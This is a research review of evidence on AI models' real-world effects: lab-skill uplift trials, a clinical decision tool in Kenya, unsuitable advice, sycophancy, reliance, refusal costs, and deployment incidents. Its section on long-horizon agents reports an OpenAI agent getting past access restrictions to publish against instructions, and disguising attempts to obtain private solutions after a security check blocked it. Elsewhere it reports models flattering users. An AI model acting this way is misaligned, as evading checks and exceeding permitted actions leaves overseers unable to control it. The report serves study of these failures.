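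The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

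The other results were more favourable to the models. In the group with models, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they finished it about six days sooner on average. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Some benefit is therefore probable, but the data don't rule out a small disadvantage.

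The transcripts and surveys help explain why models with expert-level test scores helped participants so little. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. A trained biologist might have noticed the errors, but beginners often lack the knowledge to notice them. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn by watching someone. Heavier use of models didn't predict success at growing cells.

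So few people succeeded that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted far higher success rates, 27% with models and 12% without. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, each had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

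The results come from people with limited practice in questioning AI models, using models from mid-2025. They can't show how much a 2026 model, or software built around one for laboratory work, would help a beginner. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the results to estimate worst-case risk.

Beginners did gain a lot in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where all the tasks were on a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their results often came close to or exceeded those of the models alone. The exception was a virology test that required long answers, on which beginners with and without models scored about the same. In these two studies, models helped beginners much more clearly with biology questions on a screen than with laboratory work, although the tasks and scoring differed too much for an exact comparison.

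### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Even trained professionals don't always benefit much from a model's advice. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. Professionals can also accept bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with a model whose answers or citations were sometimes wrong. The invitation didn't mention the errors. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but sometimes relied on the model when it was wrong.

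A study in Kenya had a better result, even though its assistant used GPT-4o, one of the models that failed to help the public in the UK trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult reads an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal, but a red one opens a warning that they have to acknowledge before they continue, though they can still reject the advice.

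The officers don't have to decide when to ask for help or what to tell the model, which removes some of the difficulties that participants in the UK couldn't overcome. An earlier version that gave advice on request was used in only about 60% of visits.

Penda randomly gave half the officers in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Korom and colleagues report results for 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among officers who had it, with 95% intervals in brackets.

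| Type of error | First month | Main period, March–April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Results appeared to improve after the first month, although the model was not replaced with a more capable one. Penda staff watched officers at work and found that advice was arriving too slowly because so many people were using the system at once, a problem that testing before launch had missed. Engineers fixed the delay, and managers began coaching officers and showing them how often they left red warnings unresolved. That rate was 35–40% of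 visits at first, about the same as among officers who couldn't see the warnings, but it later fell to 20%. The intervals for the two periods overlap, so the improvement is less certain than the averages suggest.

A correct warning can achieve little if the software doesn't show it to the user. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult issued several red warnings that recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. It isn't clear whether the officer saw them, because red warnings didn't yet appear reliably on the screen.

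OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Those physicians didn't know which group they were rating, which offers some protection against bias. But they saw only the written records, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the apparent improvement could come from better record-keeping. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance about whether it contained an error. Visits with the tool also took longer, a median of about 16 minutes compared with 13.

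Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. Of those treated with the tool's help, 3.8% weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those whose medicines were all appropriate (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they were satisfied to leave with a prescription.

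### Better decisions and patients' health

A later trial of the same tool used patients' health as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and again assigned officers at random (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

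Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% in the control group. The best estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

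The officers' recorded decisions again looked better with the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis as those without it, and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Better decisions may not have changed the outcome for many patients, since most people in primary care recover anyway and other parts of their lives also affect their health. Penda already had regular audits and feedback for its staff, so the tool might make more difference in clinics with weaker supervision.

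Good advice also went unused, as it had in the UK. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued a red warning and considered its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not clinically justified in 716 cases.

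Individual patients can still benefit a great deal. In a Michigan Public (2026) report, a Kenyan clinical officer says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. But a single case, like a red-teamer's transcript, can't show how common such an outcome is.

Claims that the tool is safe need the same caution. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre that supported the trial, calls the tool safe in its summary, and reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 deaths and hospital admissions to it. But even if the reviewers would have recognised every case, the rule of three shows that finding none among about 4,700 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. Over the 400,000 visits that Penda handles each year, that could mean up to about 250 serious harms. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge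 that their trial was too small to detect rare harms, and report that finding a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

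## What harm can come from answers that are accurate and not provoked by an attacker?

A true answer to an ordinary question can still harm the person who follows it. Kempermann and colleagues give the example of a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She asks a chatbot how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The chatbot recommends eating fewer calories than she uses, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist every fortnight.

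The girl is invented, but the answer came from a real model. No attacker was involved. The advice is sound for most adults who want to lose weight, so it would pass an accuracy test and a hallucination detector would not flag it. But for someone recovering from anorexia, restricting food and tracking weight can trigger a relapse. The suggestion that people with a history of disordered eating check with a professional came only in the last line, after the plan.

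Correct information can also be hard for the user to use. In another case from Kempermann and colleagues, a single father earns $18,000 a year from deliveries and odd jobs, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model's seven-step answer mentions T-bills (short-term government debt), a "CD ladder" (fixed-term deposits that end at different times) and several kinds of retirement account. The researchers worry that the complexity would lead him to put off paying his debt.

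The answer did tell him to pay off expensive debt, but first it advised him to put the whole sum into savings while he decided. If the debt costs 20% a year and savings earn 4%, leaving $3,500 in savings for a month costs him about $47. A short delay would do little damage, so the harm depends on whether the jargon would confuse him for long. Nobody tested the answer on a person in his position.

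### The same answers with and without a user profile

To find out how much such details matter, Kempermann and colleagues chose eight topics in health and personal finance, including diet, alcohol, debt and buying a home. GPT-4o drafted questions from Reddit posts, and two researchers chose six for each topic. The questions contained no personal details.

People with postgraduate degrees, who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advising, then wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 facts, such as age, income, debts, health and social network. High-vulnerability clients had several problems at once. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each topic, 72 in all.

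GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. OpenAI's o3 model scored each answer on the likelihood and severity of harm and on the safeguards it contained, and gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored the answers once for a generic user and once using a client's profile.

| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
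| Finance: GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance: Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health: GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health: Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". If the judge with the user profiles was right, the judge without them rated the answers about two points too high for the most vulnerable users and slightly too low for the least vulnerable.

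The direction of this result is easy to believe, but its size is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues told the judge with profiles that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the scoring rules suggested, and users with strong resources 1 point higher. The gap for vulnerable users was between 1.8 and 2.2 points, so this instruction could account for about half of it. They also didn't check the judge against human experts. The gap would probably be smaller for everyday questions, because they asked GPT-4o for questions whose safest answer depends heavily on the person's circumstances.

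People often tell a chatbot something about themselves. The researchers asked 100 regular users of language models per topic which of the 14 facts they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals per topic which facts mattered most for safe advice. On average, the users' top five and the professionals' top five had 4.5 facts in common for health and 3.75 for finance. The researchers then added one, three or five facts to each question and repeated the test.

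The effect of these disclosures appears substantial in Kempermann and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as minimal. Disclosing the five facts that professionals ranked highest cut the gap for vulnerable clients asking about money from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. For health questions, the gap fell by more than a third for Claude and Gemini, to 1.4 and 1.3 points. Choosing the facts by users' ranking instead worked about as well. Disclosure didn't close the gap, though, and real users may disclose less than they say they would. In the UK medical trial, people often left out symptoms listed on a sheet in front of them.

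### Warnings that never appear

Suppose a doctor asks a model for advice on a simple urinary infection. The model names the right test and antibiotic but doesn't mention telling the patient which symptoms mean she should return. Every statement in the answer is true, so a hallucination detector can't flag the omission.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a medical benchmark that counts such gaps. Its 100 cases are based on questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers listed things a doctor might do in each case, 4,249 in total, and three physicians rated every option on a nine-point scale. The benchmark counts an error when a model omits an option the physicians considered appropriate or recommends one they considered inappropriate.

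In tests that ran into June 2026, a doctor who simply followed an AI system's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Nearly all the models were better at avoiding bad recommendations than at including all the important ones.

An accuracy check on the statements in an answer covers only half of this. Wu and colleagues use two measures: precision, the share of a system's recommendations that are appropriate, and recall, the share of the necessary actions that it recommends. They combine the two as

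F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72. A checker that looked only at what the system wrote would see the 90%.

The omission figures may overstate the danger. The program that graded the answers was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without being told. But doctors don't reliably add what is missing. When 101 of them worked through the cases, access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, yet they frequently left out good suggestions the model had given.

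### Counting severe errors for more

Wu and colleagues also give more weight to severe errors, and this can change which system looks safer. In a hypothetical test, one system makes eight minor errors and no severe ones, while another makes two minor errors and two severe ones. The second makes half as many errors, but the first scores better if a severe error counts for more than three minor ones.

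Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried a cheaper way to weight medical answers by possible harm, without experts to rate each one. A program searches for phrases that could be dangerous to act on, such as instructions to stop a medicine, doses, advice about emergency care, or names of high-risk drugs. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi chose by hand. For example, discouraging someone from seeking care counts for more than urging them to seek it. The score for an answer x is

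RSHS(x) = (sum of the weights of the phrases found in x) / (1 + log(1 + length of x))

The denominator keeps long answers from scoring high just because they contain more phrases. With invented weights of 2 for "stop taking it" and 3 for "no need to see a doctor", a 60-word answer containing both phrases scores about 0.98, while a 300-word answer containing both scores about 0.75. A false statement about who discovered the drug adds nothing to the score.

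Doshi put 200 invented patient questions to three sizes of FLAN-T5, an older family of small models from Google. Here are the shares of answers that contained each kind of phrase:

| | Treatment instructions | Warnings against a drug or action | Urgent-care advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13.5% | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| Base | 2.5% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Large | 31.0% | 3.0% | 33.5% |

The largest model gave more instructions that a patient could act on, so it had more high scores. The smallest model occasionally had extreme scores, sometimes because its answers were nonsensical. Counting all errors equally would miss these differences. However, Doshi reports no accuracy scores for the same answers, so the results don't show that weighting by risk would reverse a ranking based on accuracy.

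The method's main weakness is that it doesn't check whether the advice is right. One test question is whether a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours can wait it out at home. "Go to the emergency room" is probably the safest reply, but it raises the score. The largest model's 33.5% could therefore reflect cautious advice as much as dangerous advice. Doshi acknowledges that the word patterns can miss subtle bad advice and overrate harmless text, and that the questions are stress tests unlike real consultations. Scores also rose when the prompt invited advice about treatment, so two teams using different prompts could get quite different results. The method could help decide which answers an expert should read first, but it can't be used to determine which model is safer.

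### Agreement with a user who is wrong

When someone tells a chatbot that they think they treated a friend badly, it may reply that they did what was right for them. Researchers call this excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. An accuracy test is unlikely to catch it, because there is no reference answer for whether someone owes a friend an apology.

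*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault in every one of these cases. On average, the models' answers contradicted that judgment 51% of the time.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a version of a model that either took their side or didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, so a developer who trained a model on user ratings could make the problem worse. In the version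 published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments with 2,405 participants and report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

These experiments measured what people said they would do after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they apologised. The less agreeable model may also have changed some minds by pushing back, which would widen the difference between the groups.

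In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with the second problem by including a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. In their longest study, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal dilemmas with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or were assigned no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeable version were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and slightly more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice. They spent no less time with other people, and the study found no significant change in their intellectual humility or in how well they felt others understood them. The effects were small, even though the researchers had picked topics where uncritical support was likely to do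 damage.

### Reliance that grows over weeks

Harm from reliance may not be visible in any single answer. A person who asks a chatbot for help with every small problem at work might get good advice each time and gradually stop talking to colleagues.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of such effects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. At the end of the trial, people who had chosen to spend longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, after adjustment for their levels on these measures at the start.

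The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but the participants decided how long to use it. Longer use may have made people lonely, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Most participants used it very little (the average was 5.3 minutes a day) and showed minimal emotional dependence at the start, so the trial provides little evidence about the heaviest users.

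In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants in the participants' browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small effect. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly.

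Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Some said that during the two weeks they asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. People who used AI for longer each day didn't benefit more from stopping, which is a reason to doubt that heavy use caused the loneliness in the MIT trial. People who had had an account for longer did benefit more.

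The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so expectations may have influenced their answers. The difference was still there two weeks after the trial, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey. Longer studies lose even more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year, and only 37.1% completed the second survey.

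### Are these harms too vague to test?

A developer could object that nobody can build a test for whether an answer is "unsuitable" or "too agreeable", that experts disagree about both, and that a company offering a chatbot to patients should be responsible for how they use it. Some of the evidence supports this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 answers about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed systematically because each had a coherent but different view of good care. The evidence on companion chatbots is also mixed. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how models encourage attachment, cites studies that link these chatbots to loneliness and others in which some users said a chatbot had stopped their suicidal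 thoughts.

The objection is much weaker for omissions. In the study by Wu and colleagues, three physicians rated each option, and their scores were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the options classed as appropriate or inappropriate. Experts can evidently agree on what an answer must include when the case is specific and the options are fixed.

Agreement with a mistaken user is also fairly easy to count if the mistake is clear. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a test that adds a clinician's wrong next step to a medical case and records whether the model repeats it. Experts rated how much harm 246 of these mistakes could do. Mistaken agreement is harder to count in disputes between friends, because the model receives only one side's account.

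Researchers can measure loneliness and dependence with established questionnaires, but finding the cause takes a trial with hundreds of people and a proper comparison group. Of these harms, unsuitable advice has the least settled methods of measurement. A judge with user profiles can find worrying cases, but its scores are a poor basis for a pass mark until someone compares them with experts' scores.

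A clinic that treats eating disorders knows far more about its users than the developer of its assistant does, and can forbid the assistant to give diet plans, so it bears some responsibility. A company that opens its own chatbot to everyone can't pass responsibility to a deployer, because it is both developer and deployer. It also controls things that no customer can change, such as how readily the model agrees with people or asks a question before giving advice.

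### The cost of refusing

The easiest way to avoid all these harms is to refuse to answer. A model that refused every question about weight, money or medicine would never give a teenager a dangerous diet, and its attack success rate on those subjects would be zero. It would also refuse a nurse who needs to know the maximum dose of a painkiller. None of the three standard measures records that refusal as a harm, although it might lower the accuracy score.

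Wu and colleagues also scored a doctor who does nothing, which gives a rough idea of the harm inaction can do. Inaction had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following any of the models they tested. Doctors had already decided to seek a specialist's advice about these patients, so inaction would be less dangerous for most people who ask a chatbot about their health.

People who are refused an answer may also find help elsewhere. If a share q of them get harmless advice from another source and the rest do nothing, the chance of severe harm after a refusal is 37% × (1 − q). That is lower than the 24.6% for the worst system in the test only if q is above about one third, and lower than the 2.9% for the best only if q is above 92%. Hospital doctors with colleagues nearby might find harmless advice that often, but patients who can't afford an appointment probably wouldn't.

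Testers can measure needless refusal by giving the system harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and counting the share it refuses. They can report this share alongside the attack success rate. Without it, a buyer can't tell whether a low attack success rate comes from good judgement or from a model that refuses almost everything on the subject.

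## What have records of deployed systems shown that earlier tests missed?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because it made the model agree with people far too readily. The update had done well in most of the company's checks.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decides whether to release a new version. Automated tests cover skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also do "vibe checks", in which they talk to the model at length. The safety tests that can block a release focus mostly on malicious users, though OpenAI also tests answers to questions about subjects like suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of customers and looks at their ratings and how they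 use it. OpenAI also measured hallucination, but more to track progress than to decide whether to release.

The update generally did well in automated tests, and the customers who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy. No other test in the release process measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

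The customer trial was probably the check least able to reveal the fault, because it judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up ratings. Training for this update had started to reward answers that got a thumbs-up, and OpenAI thinks this helped make the model more agreeable. If people prefer answers that agree with them, as Cheng and colleagues found, that preference distorts both the training and the trial.

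OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days could have affected many people. The company did not say how many conversations were affected or whether anyone came to harm.

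OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even when user ratings are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. The first sign of a fault nobody has thought of is more likely to be a tester's vague unease, but testers presumably also feel uneasy about some versions that turn out fine. Without knowing how often that happens, it's hard to estimate how many releases OpenAI would delay unnecessarily by keeping its promise.

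### Safeguards in long conversations

Four months later, after several cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal thoughts, but much later in the same conversation it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. According to OpenAI, this is because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

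A test that sends one message and scores one reply can't detect this, and most of the red-team researchers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used only such tests.

Even a safeguard that never weakens is more likely to fail at least once in a longer conversation, just as it is under repeated attacks. To find out whether it weakens, testers would have to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in the same conversations. OpenAI's statement doesn't include these rates.

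OpenAI has since reported large improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. In 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by a further 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, and described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These percentages all come from OpenAI's own measurements, and they are relative. The number of people who still get a poor answer also depends on the starting rate and the number of such conversations.

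### Agents that work for hours or days

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar discovery about an agent. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods and gave its own staff limited, monitored access. The model was good enough to disprove a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it also behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed.

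In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It had been told to post results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's own rules were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spending about an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access before publishing its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it, so it seems to have been useful to them. If the work had contained customer data, closing the submission would have come much too late to keep that data private.

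In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to obtain them even though they were private. A security check blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised what it was doing. It wrote, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the check.

The earlier tests suited models that work for shorter periods. Those models usually stopped at a barrier and went back to the user, so the tests were unlikely to reveal what a more persistent model would do. Many safety controls also judged one action at a time, but a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the model had recognised the tests and behaved better in them.

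OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It found that its models became worse at retaining their instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session, pauses it if something looks wrong and alerts the user. Staff then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. On 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

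This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't publish the number of tasks it replayed, the share of actions caught or the number of false alarms. The replay also tested the new safeguards against the kinds of failure that had shaped them, so it has the same weakness as rerunning a red team's old attacks after a repair. One of the "minor" misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out, but someone who rated actions by the harm they could have done might not have called it minor.

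### Invented citations in court

The public learns about failures inside a company only if the company describes them. Courts, however, publish many of their decisions, so outsiders have been able to collect examples of false statements that people relied on. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had used material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It also includes a few in which AI use was only alleged.

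Charlotin's list had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI, which copied the figures from Charlotin's page.

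In *Mata v. Avianca*, an early and widely cited case, lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research because their legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for both the original mistake and the failure to correct it, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

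Benchmarks had suggested that legal citations were a problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Court records add evidence of what happened when someone acted on such an error.

Records of AI errors in court filings show, for example, that many of the people affected had no lawyer to check the citations. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Recorded fines exceeded $1.15 million. Of 3,609 errors, 53% were citations of nonexistent cases and 26% misdescribed real ones. Checking only whether each case existed would have missed the misdescriptions.

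These errors also harm other people. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who said that such errors waste the court's and the opposing side's time and money, and may damage the reputation of judges named as having written invented opinions. Yet Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right about the law. The chance that acting on an error causes serious harm, which is part of the formula for expected harm, therefore varies a lot from case to case, even for the same kind of error.

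A court's own mistakes can be more serious. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used AI on a draft order in a case about teaching in public schools. The order included a nonexistent appeal decision, invented passages of legislation and statements from people who didn't exist. In October 2026 an appeal court moved the case to another judge and cancelled the injunction, so the people who had won it lost it, though they hadn't written the order. The appeal court also objected to how the judge had applied the law, so the invented material may not have been the only reason for its decision.

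### An audit of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested products that the public was already using. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions were based on real searches by the broadcasters' audiences. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

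They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), which includes giving no source at all, so the 45% is not a hallucination rate. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers overall, and the rate for each of the four assistants was similar, at 18–22%. But Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the others had them in no more than 24%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference, the largest between the assistants.

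Results also varied a lot between questions. The table leaves out sourcing problems:

| Question | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |

The first two are like the questions in SimpleQA, which have short answers that don't change. The assistants did much worse on fast-changing events and on questions that mix fact with opinion. Outdated information was one of the most common faults. In late May 2025, three of the assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope in some answers, although he had died in April. One of these answers also gave the date of his death.

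Nobody relied on the answers in the audit, so it can't show what harm the errors would cause. The EBU uses surveys to fill part of this gap. Just over a third of UK adults say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% say they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A broadcaster could therefore lose its audience's trust because of an AI's mistake. In the audit, 15% of answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content significantly misrepresented it. Readers are unlikely to discover this, since the journalists reported that checking one answer could take several hours.

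The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, which gives them an interest in the result. The test also differed from normal use. Each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, and broadcasters that usually block AI assistants from their sites gave them access for the test.

For the BBC's questions alone, 51% of answers had significant problems in a first round in December 2024, and 37% did in the second. The comparison is rough. The first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones, so the products may have improved by more than the figures suggest. But the second round probably had fewer questions about developing stories, which would have made it easier. Companies have since updated most of these assistants, so the audit is weak evidence of how accurate they are now.

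### Why a count of reports is not an error rate

Nobody knows how many court documents people write with AI, so Charlotin's 2,184 cases have no denominator. The number of published cases depends on three things:

published cases = N × f × s

Here N is the number of documents written with AI, f the share that contain an invented citation, and s the share of those that somebody notices and a court mentions in a decision. All three can change at once, as in this hypothetical example:

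| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Documents with an invented citation | 1% (1,000) | 0.5% (2,000) |
| Of these, noticed and published | 10% (100) | 20% (400) |

Published cases have quadrupled even though the tools make half as many mistakes per document, so the 400 cases don't show that AI has become less reliable. But the number of documents with invented citations has doubled, so courts and opposing parties have more of them to deal with.

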